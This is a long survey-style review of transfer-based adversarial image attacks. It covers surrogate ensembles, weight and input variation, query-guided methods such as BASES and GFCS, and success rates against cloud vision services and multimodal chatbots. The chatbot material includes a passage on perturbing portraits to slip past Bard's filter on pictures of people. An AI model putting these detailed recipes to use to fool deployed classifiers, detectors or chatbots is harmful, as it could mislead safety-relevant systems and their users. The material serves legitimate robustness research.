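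With a budget of 16/255, average success rose from 70.5% to 98.4% on eight transformers and from 48.1% to 88.3% on eight mostly convolutional victims. Part of this gain came from better optimisation, because plain averaging hadn't finished optimising and fooled some of its own surrogates less than 80% of the time. Reweighting and larger steps alone raised success to 89.2% and 66.9%, so the variants added about 9 and 21 points. The full attack needs about six times as much computation as plain averaging, plus one-time tuning. The tuning requires several real models, so the attack can only extend a real ensemble.

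### Varying the weights

Training produces one set of weights, although many others would fit the training data about as well. Bayesian statistics gives each set a posterior probability, which measures how plausible it is given the data. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) proposed drawing surrogates from this distribution and looking for an image that lowers the average probability they assign to the true label.

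The exact posterior is too complex to compute for a deep network. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) begin with a crude approximation, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. They can then draw a surrogate by adding random noise to every weight. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, this raised I-FGSM's average success rate on six other architectures from 43.1% to 57.4%.

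They then fine-tuned the network so that its noisy copies would work better. Their approximation amounts to minimising

$$L(w) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_w L(w)\|_2,$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $w$ the weights and $\lambda$ a constant. The second term penalises weights near which the loss rises steeply, so this is a search for weight flatness. Success rose to 79.0%. Replacing the uniform noise with noise fitted to the path the weights took during training raised it to 83.4%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 8/255, the full method fooled DenseNet 98.0% of the time and Inception v3 73.1%, compared with 35.6% and 15.6% for plain I-FGSM.

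These gains could come from having many surrogates or from having flatter ones. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, separate the two better. Their method, whose name stands for "large geometric vicinity", works as follows:

1. Take a trained ResNet-50 and train it for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the rate at which its training began.
2. Save the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 sets.
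3. Shuffle the sets and run I-FGSM, using a different set at each step.

The high learning rate moves the weights far from where they started. It also makes the networks less accurate: the 40 together reach 70.8%, compared with 76.1% for the original. The table averages the success rates on eight convolutional victims, one of which is also a ResNet-50, with 2,000 images and a budget of 4/255.

| Surrogate | Average success (%) |
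|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 23.1 |
| Original, random noise on its weights | 31.4 |
| Ghost Networks | 33.6 |
| One network with the mean of the 40 weight sets | 50.3 |
| The same network, random noise on its weights | 55.8 |
| All 40 weight sets in turn (LGV) | 70.9 |

The network with the mean weights is a single model in a much flatter region, and it accounts for 27 of LGV's 48 points. The other 21 require variation in the weights. Random noise supplies only about a quarter of them, so training evidently moves the weights in more useful directions than noise does. Some of these directions carry over between networks. When Gubri and colleagues took the deviations of the 40 sets of weights from their mean in one ResNet-50 and added them to the mean weights of another, the result beat random noise by 8.6 points on average.

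An attacker who trains a surrogate from scratch can save variants of it during training. In the checkpoint method of Li and colleagues, the attacker trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, saves its weights at intervals and drops any checkpoint whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value. The attacker then ranks the rest by the gap between training and validation accuracy (a small gap means little overfitting) and keeps about 40. Each attack step averages their gradients.

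On CIFAR-10, this method fooled four convolutional victims 99.9% of the time on average. The average was still 98.4% with a surrogate trained on only 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, and it stayed there when the victims trained on the other 45,000. When the surrogate's training images came from a different collection, it was 98.2%. The budget of 16/255, twice what the AdaEA study used on CIFAR-10, makes these rates look better than they are. Plain averaging over four real networks reached 91.7% in the same test. On ImageNet, the average was 58.9% with half the training data and 61.2% with all of it.

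Li and colleagues also enlarged the real ensemble to 40 networks, ten from each of four architectures, and it reached 98.2%, slightly less than the checkpoints' 99.9%. They conclude that one model's checkpoints generalise better than an ordinary ensemble of the same size. But the 40 real networks were fully trained, and Miller and Vosoughi had already found that adversarial examples often transfer better when built on undertrained surrogates. A fairer comparison would use 40 early checkpoints from four architectures as the real ensemble.

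CORTA replaces sampling with a penalty. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, want an image that would still fool the surrogate if its weights changed somewhat. Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. A small change $\delta$ to the weights then changes the logits by about $A\delta$, and

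$$\|A\delta\|_2 \le \|A\|_F\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $\|A\|_F$ again measures the overall size of the matrix. Penalising $\|A\|_F^2$ therefore limits the damage that even the worst small change could do. CORTA also blends the network's internal responses to the clean and the altered image at random, to imitate models that represent images differently. Its abstract reports a gain of 19.1 points over the best earlier method. Microsoft's summary of the paper gives this as the gain for a single pair of models, from ResNet-18 to Swin-B on CIFAR-100, so it isn't an average.

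### Varying the input

Transforming the image is another way to vary the model. If $f$ is a classifier and $T$ a transformation such as resizing, then $f(T(x))$ is also a classifier of $x$, with $T$ as an extra first layer. Averaging gradients over several transformations is the same as attacking several such classifiers. For changes in brightness, the link to the weights is exact. If the first layer computes $Wx+b$, then

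$$W(sx)+b = (sW)x+b,$$

so multiplying the image by $s$ has the same effect as multiplying the first layer's weights by $s$.

The scale-invariant method (SIM) uses scaled copies of an image in place of extra models. At each step it multiplies the image by several different factors, computes the gradient of each copy's loss with respect to the original pixels, and averages these gradients before taking a momentum step. A copy helps only if the network still recognises the transformed image, because otherwise using it is like adding a bad classifier. The diverse-inputs method (DIM) instead randomly resizes and pads the image. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) varies both the model's weights and the input, and describes this as attacking infinitely many substitute models with input augmentations.

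Changing the input seems to provide a benefit that changing the weights does not. When Gubri and colleagues combined LGV with random resizing and momentum, its average success rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, and its success on Inception v3, the hardest model to fool, rose from 25.3% to 45.4%. Momentum alone accounted for only about three points of the increase in the average. Combining LGV with Ghost Networks lowered the average slightly, to 69.0%. Gubri and colleagues suspect that altering the computation is a quick but poor approximation of altering the weights.

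### One base model against four real ones

In the ensemble table of Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Ghost Networks average 43.9%, LGV 58.8% and the "more Bayesian" method, listed as MBA, 74.1%. Plain averaging over four convolutional networks reaches 66.8%. The Ghost Networks scores suggest that ResNet-50 was the only surrogate, and the other two virtual ensembles seem to have used it alone too.

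LGV fools Inception v3 only 80.6% of the time, while plain averaging, which used that network as a surrogate, fools it 99.5% of the time. The Bayesian method's untargeted scores don't show whether it also used Inception v3, because it fools all four networks at least 96.5% of the time. Its targeted scores suggest that it didn't, since it succeeds 97.1% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 39.4% on Inception v3. A targeted attack that had Inception v3 among its surrogates should do far better on it, and plain averaging reaches 98.9%.

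On that reading, the table below compares variants of one network with four real ones. It gives average success in percent and leaves out the four convolutional networks. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, and OPS combines transformations with random perturbations.

| What varies | Method | 4 transformers | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Momentum only | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| Computation | Ghost Networks | 24.7 | 34.5 |
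| Weights | LGV | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Weights | Bayesian | 71.0 | 56.6 |
| Input | SIM | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Input | DIM | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| Input | BSR | 77.1 | 54.3 |
| Input | OPS | 94.8 | 82.0 |
| Four real networks | Plain averaging | 54.4 | 50.4 |

The Bayesian method is the best only among the attacks the benchmark classes as ensembles. OPS, which the benchmark lists under input transformations, averages 91.2% over all thirteen models. The figure for Ghost Networks may be too low, because their 9.9% on Swin is well below the 28.1% that momentum alone achieves. They do beat momentum on the other three transformers.

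The methods also differ greatly in the computation and data they need. LGV and the Bayesian method require extra training on the original task's data, which may not be available to an attacker who has only downloaded a model. Input transformations need no training, but many of them compute several gradients per step. Wang and colleagues warn that many recent attacks raise their success rates this way and ask researchers to report the computation used, which their own tables omit. With the same number of transformed copies, four real networks might well beat one.

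### What a single architecture cannot supply

A variant of a ResNet-50 has the same architecture, sometimes with an extra first layer, so it can't make the mistakes that come from a transformer's design. The Bayesian argument has the same limit. It works best if the victim's weights are likely under the surrogate's posterior, but that distribution doesn't include a transformer's weights. Adversarial examples built on a virtual ensemble should therefore transfer well to relatives of its base model and poorly to transformers.

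Li and colleagues' checkpoint experiments on ImageNet at first seem to confirm this. The table shows the average success rate of I-FGSM, with a budget of 16/255, against four convolutional and four transformer victims. The real ensemble consists of ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny.

| Surrogates | Convolutional victims | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Four real networks | 52.4 | 37.6 |
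| ResNet-18, LGV | 85.2 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints | 89.1 | 33.3 |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints, four per step | 82.1 | 26.8 |
| ViT-Tiny checkpoints | 40.7 | 45.9 |
| Checkpoints of both | 91.1 | 61.8 |

With four gradients per step, the ResNet-18 checkpoints beat the real ensemble by 30 points on convolutional victims but did 11 points worse on transformers. Adding checkpoints of a small transformer nearly doubled the success on transformers and hardly changed the result on convolutional victims, as one would expect if the transformer supplied something that ResNet-18 could not.

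But when Li and colleagues kept only the ResNet-18 checkpoints and added momentum and random resizing, success on the transformers rose to 61.0%, almost as much as from adding ViT-Tiny. Much of the shortfall on transformers therefore came from a weak base attack rather than from surrogates that lacked the errors peculiar to transformers. The benchmark supports this, since OPS fooled transformers 94.8% of the time with only a ResNet-50. At a budget of 16/255, an attacker seldom needs those errors if any wrong label will do. They may matter more at smaller budgets, where the same attacks can change each pixel less.

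A second architecture is still worth adding if it takes little extra work, but it doesn't help every method. Mixing LGV variants of ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny gave attack success rates of 71.8% on convolutional victims and 28.8% on transformers. ResNet-18 alone did at least as well on transformers and 13 points better on convolutional ones.

### Forcing a chosen label

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer, because the features that the surrogate associates with the target class must also lead the victim to predict that class. SASD-WS prepares a surrogate for this by combining self-distillation, which trains a network to imitate an earlier version of itself, with sharpness-aware minimisation, which flattens the loss. It then rescales the weights so that one network approximates the average of many pruned copies, each with some connections removed. Unlike with the other virtual ensembles, the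 attacker never runs the individual members.

In Wang and colleagues' targeted test, SASD-WS averages 42.2%, the Bayesian method 40.5% and plain averaging 26.2%. The gap is wider on the four transformers, where the two virtual ensembles reach 38.0% and 40.7% and plain averaging gets 0.6%. Plain averaging is a weak baseline, though. It nearly always hits the target on three of its listed surrogates and almost never on other models, and Zhao and colleagues had already reduced this kind of overfitting with random resizing and a different loss. L2T, which transforms the input and learns at each step which combination of transformations to apply, did better than all three methods. It averaged 56.6% overall and 73.7% on the transformers, with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate.

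## Adjusting the surrogate weights with a few queries to the victim

Most of the attacks so far finish the image before submitting it to the victim. An attacker who can submit several images might do better by using the results. In a hybrid attack, the attacker still computes every perturbation on surrogates, and uses the victim's outputs only to choose how to weight the surrogates or which direction to try next. The best-known attack that adjusts the weights, BASES, forced a chosen label on more than 95% of images with an average of three queries or fewer. But in a later benchmark, no method of adjusting the weights beat weighting the surrogates equally and using the queries only to check whether an image had worked.

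### From pixels to weights

An attacker without surrogates can estimate the victim's gradient from its scores by raising and lowering one brightness value at a time and comparing the losses. For an image with 150,528 values, one gradient takes about 300,000 queries. Other estimates need fewer queries, but *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) notes that a query attack may still need tens of thousands per image, which costs money and may alert the victim's owner. *Consistency Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black Box Adversarial Attacks in Low Dimensional Spaces* (2021) reports that the best methods of the time needed a few hundred queries on average, or even thousands.

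Using surrogates to guide the search reduces the number of queries needed. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2020) starts an ordinary query search from adversarial examples built on surrogates. P-RGF (2019) estimates the victim's gradient from random directions but favours those close to a surrogate's gradient. Output-diversified sampling (ODS, 2020) takes a randomly weighted sum of a surrogate's class scores and tries the gradient of that sum as a search direction. Since ImageNet has 1,000 classes, this confines the search to 1,000 dimensions. TREMBA trains a network to generate perturbations that fool the surrogates, then searches over 1,568 numbers that control the generator. It needs a separate generator for every target label.

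### How BASES works

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, went further and searched only over the surrogates' weights. Let $L_i$ be surrogate $i$'s loss for the target label $y^{*}$, let $L_v$ be the victim's loss, and let the $N$ weights $w_i$ add up to one. The attack solves one problem inside another:

$$\min_{w}\; L_v\big(x^{*}(w),\,y^{*}\big), \qquad x^{*}(w)=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L_i(x',y^{*}).$$

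The inner problem, on the right, is an ordinary ensemble attack and needs no queries. The outer problem needs queries but has only $N$ numbers to adjust. BASES handles the two together:

1. Give every surrogate the weight $1/N$, run ten PGD steps on the weighted loss and submit the image. Stop if the victim returns the target label.
2. Otherwise, pick one surrogate. Make one set of weights with that surrogate's weight slightly higher and another with it slightly lower, and rescale both sets to add up to one.
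3. Build an image for each set and submit both.
4. Keep the weights and the perturbation that gave the victim the lower loss, then repeat from step 2 with another surrogate.

With 20 surrogates, every weight starts at 0.05 and changes by 0.005 at a time.

Cai and colleagues average the surrogates' losses, which did at least as well as averaging logits or probabilities in a targeted test on 100 images. Their loss is the highest non-target logit minus the target logit. Unlike cross-entropy, it has a gradient with respect to the logits that is the same size for every surrogate until the target leads by a set margin. This may be why averaging losses did better in this test than in the untargeted comparisons described earlier.

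### Results with small and large pools

The main test used 1,000 images from the 2017 contest with their supplied target labels, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 16 brightness steps. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack and the success rate. BASES was limited to 50 queries per image and the other attacks to 500. GFCS is a hybrid attack described below.

| Attack | Numbers to search | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
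|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 7,500 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| ODS | 1,000 | 261 queries, 49.0% | 266 queries, 49.7% | 270 queries, 42.7% |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 92 queries, 89.2% | 70 queries, 90.5% | 100 queries, 85.1% |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 101 queries, 89.1% | 76 queries, 95.2% | 86 queries, 92.9% |
| BASES | 20 | 3.0 queries, 95.9% | 1.8 queries, 99.4% | 1.8 queries, 99.7% |

TREMBA's generator was trained on only four surrogates, while BASES used 20, so the table does not compare them on equal terms. GFCS had the same 20 surrogates as BASES but uses only one for each query, whereas BASES optimises each image against all 20 before submitting it.

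A smaller test on 100 images varied the number of surrogates. With 20 surrogates, success on VGG-19 rose from 54% at the first query to 96% by the fiftieth, and success on the other two victims reached 100%. With ten, success on DenseNet-121 reached 98%. Four surrogates did worse on all three victims, though success rose quickly with more queries. With four, BASES still beat TREMBA when queries were few, but TREMBA could overtake it with more queries. Building one image on a single graphics card took about 2.4 seconds with four surrogates, 9.6 with ten and 18 with twenty.

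The supplement to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* shows the effect of pool size more fully for object detectors. The goal was to make a detector miss a stop sign in each of 100 photographs, again with at most 50 queries.

| Surrogates | RetinaNet | RepPoints | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 queries, 81% | 8.0 queries, 86% | 8.5 queries, 74% |
| 3 | 3.9 queries, 100% | 2.8 queries, 99% | 5.4 queries, 95% |
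| 4 | 2.2 queries, 100% | 2.2 queries, 98% | 2.1 queries, 97% |
| 5 | 2.0 queries, 100% | 2.1 queries, 99% | 2.1 queries, 99% |

With two surrogates, the first image fooled RetinaNet only 27% of the time, which left room for further queries to triple the success rate. With five surrogates, few images needed more than a couple of attempts.

Cai and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for an image. They chose 100 images that the service labelled correctly and used all 20 surrogates with a budget of 12 brightness steps. The untargeted attack succeeded on 91% of the images with 2.9 queries on average, compared with the 8 queries reported for TREMBA in a similar experiment. Any change to the top label counted as a success. The service's labels range from species to broad categories, so the 91% may include some harmless changes, such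 as from "dog" to "mammal".

### Following one surrogate's gradient at a time

*Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) presents GFCS, an attack on victims that reveal their class scores. GFCS searches over the image itself and uses surrogates to choose the direction of almost every step. It picks a surrogate at random, computes its loss gradient at the current image and tries a fixed-length step forwards along it, then backwards if the first step doesn't improve the victim's loss. It keeps the first step that does. If neither works, it tries another surrogate. Once every surrogate has failed at that image, it tries random ODS directions until one works, then returns to the gradients.

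The main test was untargeted, with 2,000 images per victim and up to 10,000 queries per image. The perturbation limit was a root-mean-square change of about eight brightness steps. The single surrogate was ResNet-152, and the set of four was VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2. The last two columns show how often the attack succeeded without its fallback.

| Victim | GFCS, one surrogate | Gradients only, one surrogate | Gradients only, four surrogates |
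|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | median 6 queries, 99.9% | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-50 | median 4 queries, 99.9% | 75.9% | 96.5% |
| Inception v3 | median 18 queries, 98.6% | 38.3% | 80.2% |

Feedback from the victim clearly matters when the attacker has one surrogate, because the fallback is a random search that needs this feedback to make progress. Adding surrogates replaces most of that search. Against VGG-16, adding a pool of surrogates that included VGG-19 helped almost as much as the fallback had. Inception v3, which had no closely related model in either set of surrogates, remained the hardest victim.

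Lord and colleagues conclude that the networks they tested learn very similar functions, and that earlier hybrid attacks made too little use of transfer. Making the steps of one ODS attack ten times longer cut its median query count on VGG-16 from 117 to 15. Published query counts can therefore depend as much on tuning as on the idea behind the attack.

### TransferBench

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adjusting an attack after each query helps at all. It criticises earlier evaluations for using surrogates that suited the victim too well and victims that had no defences, and for not checking whether the adjustments were necessary. *RobustBlack* (2024) similarly objects that researchers still design and test black-box attacks with large perturbation budgets, small architectures and victims that aren't robust.

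The benchmark covers 15 attacks and 11 victim models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in what the paper's abstract counts as 17 settings and the project's website as 16. The settings are of three types:

- **Homogeneous:** the surrogates resemble the victim's architecture.
- **Heterogeneous:** the surrogates and the victim come from different families.
- **Robust:** the victims include models hardened against adversarial examples.

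Brau and colleagues keep query budgets consistent and record both the success rate and the average number of queries per success. Their slides list eight attacks that use queries to refine the image, including BASES, GFCS, an ODS attack and Suya and colleagues' hybrid. Six originally used three or four surrogates, one used ten and BASES used twenty, so differences in the attacks' published success rates reflect the surrogate pools as well as the algorithms.

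The benchmark adds query-free attacks and a "naïve average" as baselines. The query-free attacks transfer an image without first testing it on the victim. The naïve average gives every surrogate the same weight throughout and queries the victim only to check whether each image succeeds. Like BASES, it can stop as soon as one does, but it doesn't use the victim's responses for anything else. Comparing BASES with this baseline separates the benefit of feedback from the benefit of several attempts.

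In *TransferBench*, Brau and colleagues report that refining the weights with queries never improved on the naïve average, and that checking for success without updating the weights did better. The abstract makes the slightly milder claim that refinement "offers little to no benefit". Existing methods did worse than the baselines in all three types of setting, and robust victims remained difficult for every approach.

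The choice of surrogates mattered far more. Success was high when the surrogates resembled the victim and fell sharply when they came from other families. Brau and colleagues conclude that most of the gains in earlier papers came from this similarity rather than from the design of the algorithms.

### Where the gains in BASES came from

The two papers seem to contradict each other, because success on VGG-19 rose from 54% to 96% as BASES made more queries. But the 54% comes from one attempt and the 96% from fifty. The rise doesn't show what 49 more attempts with equal weights would have achieved, and several of Cai and colleagues' own results suggest that they would have achieved a lot.

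The pool included models from the same family as each victim, with VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. Enlarging the pool from four models to ten added the first DenseNet and the ResNeXt, so those tests changed both the pool's size and its similarity to the victims. The match was even closer in a TinyImageNet test against DenseNet-121, where three of the 16 surrogates were DenseNets. BASES made the victim output the chosen label every time, with an average of 1.5 queries, compared with 89.8% of the time and 1,959 queries for the Simulator Attack, which trains an imitation of the victim.

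With such a pool, the first image, made with equal weights, often worked. On DenseNet-121, it produced the target label 75.5% of the time, and in untargeted attacks it succeeded more than 94% of the time. When Cai and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with the victim's least likely label as the target, the median was still one query, so BASES never adjusted a weight for more than half of those images.

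Even when the attack did adjust the weights, it could hardly change them. Fifty queries allow about 25 updates, each of which changes one of 20 weights by a tenth of its starting value. If the victim were a transformer and every update favoured ViT-B-16, the only transformer in the pool, that model's weight would still rise only from 5% to less than 7%. Cai and colleagues also tried steps from a fifth to four times the usual size and found that the choice made little difference to the attack. If reweighting accounted for most of the attack's success, steps a fifth of the usual size should have made it noticeably worse.

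Further optimisation is a more likely cause. The pseudocode keeps the better perturbation from each pair and lets the next run start from it, so each round apparently adds ten more steps on the surrogates. By the fiftieth query, an image would have had about 260 steps instead of ten. Zhao and colleagues had already shown that targeted attacks benefit from hundreds of steps, even without feedback from the victim. The naïve average would benefit in the same way if optimisation continued between checks.

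Cai and colleagues' attack on victims that return only a label comes close to testing this. They ran BASES against VGG-19 with 20 surrogates and saved the image from every step. They then submitted these images, in the order they were made, to each of six other models until the model returned the target label. The six models' labels determined when the attack stopped but had no influence on the images. The attack still succeeded almost 100% of the time on the five convolutional victims. On ViT-L-16, success rose from 18% with the first image to 63% when the later images were also tried. The images did depend on feedback from VGG-19, whose scores guided the sequence, but VGG-19 was in effect a twenty-first surrogate.

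Cai and colleagues also tried replacing the queries with the exact gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the weights, which a real attacker couldn't compute, and the success rate hardly changed. This could mean that testing one weight at a time is as good as following the full gradient, as they infer, or that small changes in the weights make little difference.

### When feedback might still help

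Large changes in the weights can determine whether an attack succeeds. Cai and colleagues mapped a victim's loss over every possible weighting of three surrogates (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet) for individual images, and found that some weightings fooled the victim while others failed. With only three surrogates, an attacker can cover much of that range in a few queries. Large weight changes may also explain the stop-sign attack on RetinaNet, where success rose from 27% to 81% with two surrogates, but that result also lacks a comparison with fixed weights.

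Cai and colleagues also tried using the victim's feedback to change pixels instead of weights. They took the equal-weight images that had failed on the first query and continued with Square Attack, which makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. On DenseNet-121, up to 500 queries raised the success rate only from 75.5% to 83.8%, compared with 99.4% for BASES. This is good evidence against searching over pixels when queries are scarce. It doesn't show that the weights need adjusting, because continuing the equal-weight attack on the surrogates might also have raised the success rate.

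*BlackboxBench* compares attacks that use the victim's scores only with one another, and ranks MCG, which also learns from surrogate models, first. A hybrid attack can therefore be the best of the score-based attacks and still do worse than equal weights with repeated checks. But equal weighting can't recover when none of its images transfer, whereas GFCS can fall back on a longer search. With one surrogate and thousands of queries, that fallback raised success on Inception v3 from 38.3% to 98.6%.

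For an attacker limited to a few queries, the evidence favours choosing surrogates that resemble the victim and optimising the image for longer. TransferBench's direct comparison is stronger evidence than the rise in BASES's success rate, because only TransferBench gives the fixed-weight attack the same chance to try again. That comparison also means that hiding scores gives a service little protection, since an attacker can tell from the label alone whether an image has worked.

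## Results against commercial vision services and multimodal chatbots

Most of the tests so far were on public ImageNet classifiers, usually trained on the same photographs as the surrogates. Commercial systems may differ much more from the surrogates, and their owners update them. These systems also answer in labels or sentences that somebody must interpret before counting an attack as a success. In 2022, attacks with a single surrogate mostly failed on cloud labelling services. Attacks on chatbots have become much stronger since 2023, and in September 2026 one attack redirected the descriptions given by six commercial chatbots about four times out of five.

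### Cloud labelling services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They combined different surrogates, training procedures and attack algorithms into 180 settings and applied each to the same 200 photographs from ten ImageNet categories, which produced 36,000 adversarial examples. Every attack used a single surrogate, so the study shows what an attacker achieves without an ensemble.

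The services return several labels, each with a confidence score. A photograph of a baseball may be labeled "sports", "sphere" and "baseball". For each category, Mao and colleagues therefore picked by hand the acceptable labels from those a service gave the original photographs. They counted an adversarial example as misclassified if no acceptable label stayed above a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and AWS, or 10% for the other two. They counted a "match" if the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate.

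The table shows the results in percent. The first and third columns are averages over all settings with ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Misclassified, average attack | Misclassified, random patterns | Match, average attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 39.1 | 10.0 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 36.7 | 2.9 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 16.5 | 3.8 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 25.4 | 9.7 |

The random patterns moved every brightness value up or down by the full budget, without using any gradient. Mao and colleagues drew new patterns for each photograph until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. These patterns did better than FGSM, for which the study's regression gives roughly 14% to 30% depending on the service. Selection may be part of the reason, because random noise mainly fools a surrogate on photographs that are easy to misread. But the budget was a tenth of the brightness range, or 25.5 steps, and Mao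 and colleagues acknowledge that people could see some of the noise. At that size, much of the success probably came from general damage to the picture. The overall size of the perturbation correlated with the misclassification rate at above 0.8.

Several laboratory findings did not hold on the services:

- *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* had found that simpler surrogates work better. On the services, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well on objects, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs by about eight points.
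- An earlier comparison of 18 classifiers had singled out VGGs as the best surrogates. No architecture stood out here.
- Raising the surrogate's logit for the wrong label further above the next-highest one did not reliably help. The gap between the two probabilities predicted success better.

Surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet were more accurate. Against the services, they produced slightly more matches but slightly fewer misclassifications, so a surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to how closely it resembles the victim model.

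FGSM fooled the services about seven percentage points more often than PGD, so its advantage in laboratory tests did hold. This version of PGD used no momentum, so the comparison is weak evidence about the attacks that later researchers combine with ensembles.

Mao and colleagues also present their match rates as evidence against the 2016 finding that target labels almost never transfer from one surrogate. This evidence is weak because their surrogates had only ten categories, which left few wrong labels to match, and because a match counted even if the service also returned the correct label. The 91% result on Google Cloud Vision from Cai and colleagues suggests that ensembles do far better, although Cai and colleagues counted successes more loosely.

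### Bard and its contemporaries

In a multimodal chatbot, an image encoder turns a picture into embeddings, and a language model uses them to write the answer. A commercial chatbot's encoder is private, but it may represent pictures much as public encoders such as CLIP do. The attacker therefore uses public encoders as surrogates and alters the image to move its embedding towards a target picture's embedding or, in an untargeted attack, away from the original's.

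Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested the untargeted version on Bard, then Google's chatbot, in September 2023. They altered 100 photographs using three public encoders, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a variant of the common weakness attack. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong, and didn't count wrong colours or invented background details. Bard got the main object wrong in 22% of the images, in one case describing a stone castle as two men, and refused to describe another 5%. It made no such errors on the unaltered photographs.

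A second attack was designed to make three open chatbots produce a chosen sentence, and its images fooled Bard only 10% of the time. Dong and colleagues suggest that commercial and open systems have similar image encoders but very different language models, which would make the encoders the better target.

The images from the encoder attack also fooled other chatbots without any changes. Baidu's ERNIE Bot failed on 86% of them, OpenAI's GPT-4V on 45% and Microsoft's Bing Chat on 26%. Bing Chat rejected another 30% because it detected the noise. Whether a rejection counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues, who also tested Bard, list refusal as one of three kinds of wrong behaviour, along with misdescription and "blindness".

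The evidence that the ensemble helped is weak. In a test on 20 images, adversarial examples built on one encoder fooled Bard on at most one image, those built on two encoders fooled it on two or three, and those built on all three fooled it on four.

Dong and colleagues also attacked the filter that made Bard refuse pictures of people. At 16/255, only 4% of the altered portraits from one collection and 8% from another got past it, although they write that Bard's filters are easy to evade. Doubling the perturbation limit raised these figures to 7% and 38%.

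In a later, targeted attack, *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024) used a diffusion model to embed the meaning of a chosen caption in a photograph. It reports success rates of 58% on ERNIE Bot, 37% on GPT-4V, 26% on Microsoft's Copilot and 17% on Google's Gemini.

### Twelve encoders

The scaling study by Liu and colleagues, which used up to 64 classifiers, also tested attacks on chatbots. For these attacks, they used twelve public encoders, most of them versions of CLIP, and altered 100 photographs to bring their encodings closer to those of pictures of a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird. The table gives the percentage of images that each chatbot described as containing the target, with ranges from the hardest target to the easiest.

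| Chatbot | 8/255, range | 8/255, average | 16/255, range | 16/255, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22–58 | 47 | 52–99 | 86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18–56 | 38 | 42–91 | 73 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16–40 | 32 | 50–92 | 78 |

The car was the hardest target for all three chatbots, and the cat was the easiest. Liu and colleagues' headline figure of over 90% for GPT-4o holds for three of the five targets.

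These rates use a lenient rule, which counted a chatbot as fooled if a GPT model judged that its description mentioned the target. A chatbot that reported a dog with a faint cat in the background would count. Liu and colleagues also used a stricter rule that excluded descriptions mentioning noise, poor quality or manipulation. Success at 8/255 was about ten points lower under this rule but still rose with the number of encoders. They report only the lenient rule at 16/255, where a chatbot is more likely to notice the noise. Their table also gives no results for unaltered photographs, a few of which may already have shown a target, since ImageNet contains dozens of kinds of bird.

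Liu and colleagues report a success rate 40% higher than that of the Bard study by Dong and colleagues, but the two results can't be compared directly. Dong and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on older chatbots and counted a success only when the chatbot misidentified the main object, which is a harder test than requiring a mention.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* introduced M-Attack, which matches randomly cropped parts of the altered image to a target image. The paper's full title gives a success rate of over 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. FOA-Attack, from the same year, also matches small patches of the two images.

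In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran both attacks on newer chatbots in September 2026 and compared them with their own, O-Attack. Earlier attacks had mostly compared only the encoders' final outputs. Nie and colleagues found that several of an encoder's late layers already represent a picture and its caption similarly, and that some of these layers resembled the victim's encoder more closely than the final layer did. O-Attack therefore matches the target at many late layers, varies the encoders at random during the attack, and penalises images that work on some surrogates but not others.

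All three attacks used the same three versions of CLIP as surrogates and a budget of 16/255. Each of 1,000 photographs had its own target picture. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the chatbot's description of the altered version was close enough to its description of the target to count as a success.

| Chatbot | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 77.2 |
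| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 81.6 |
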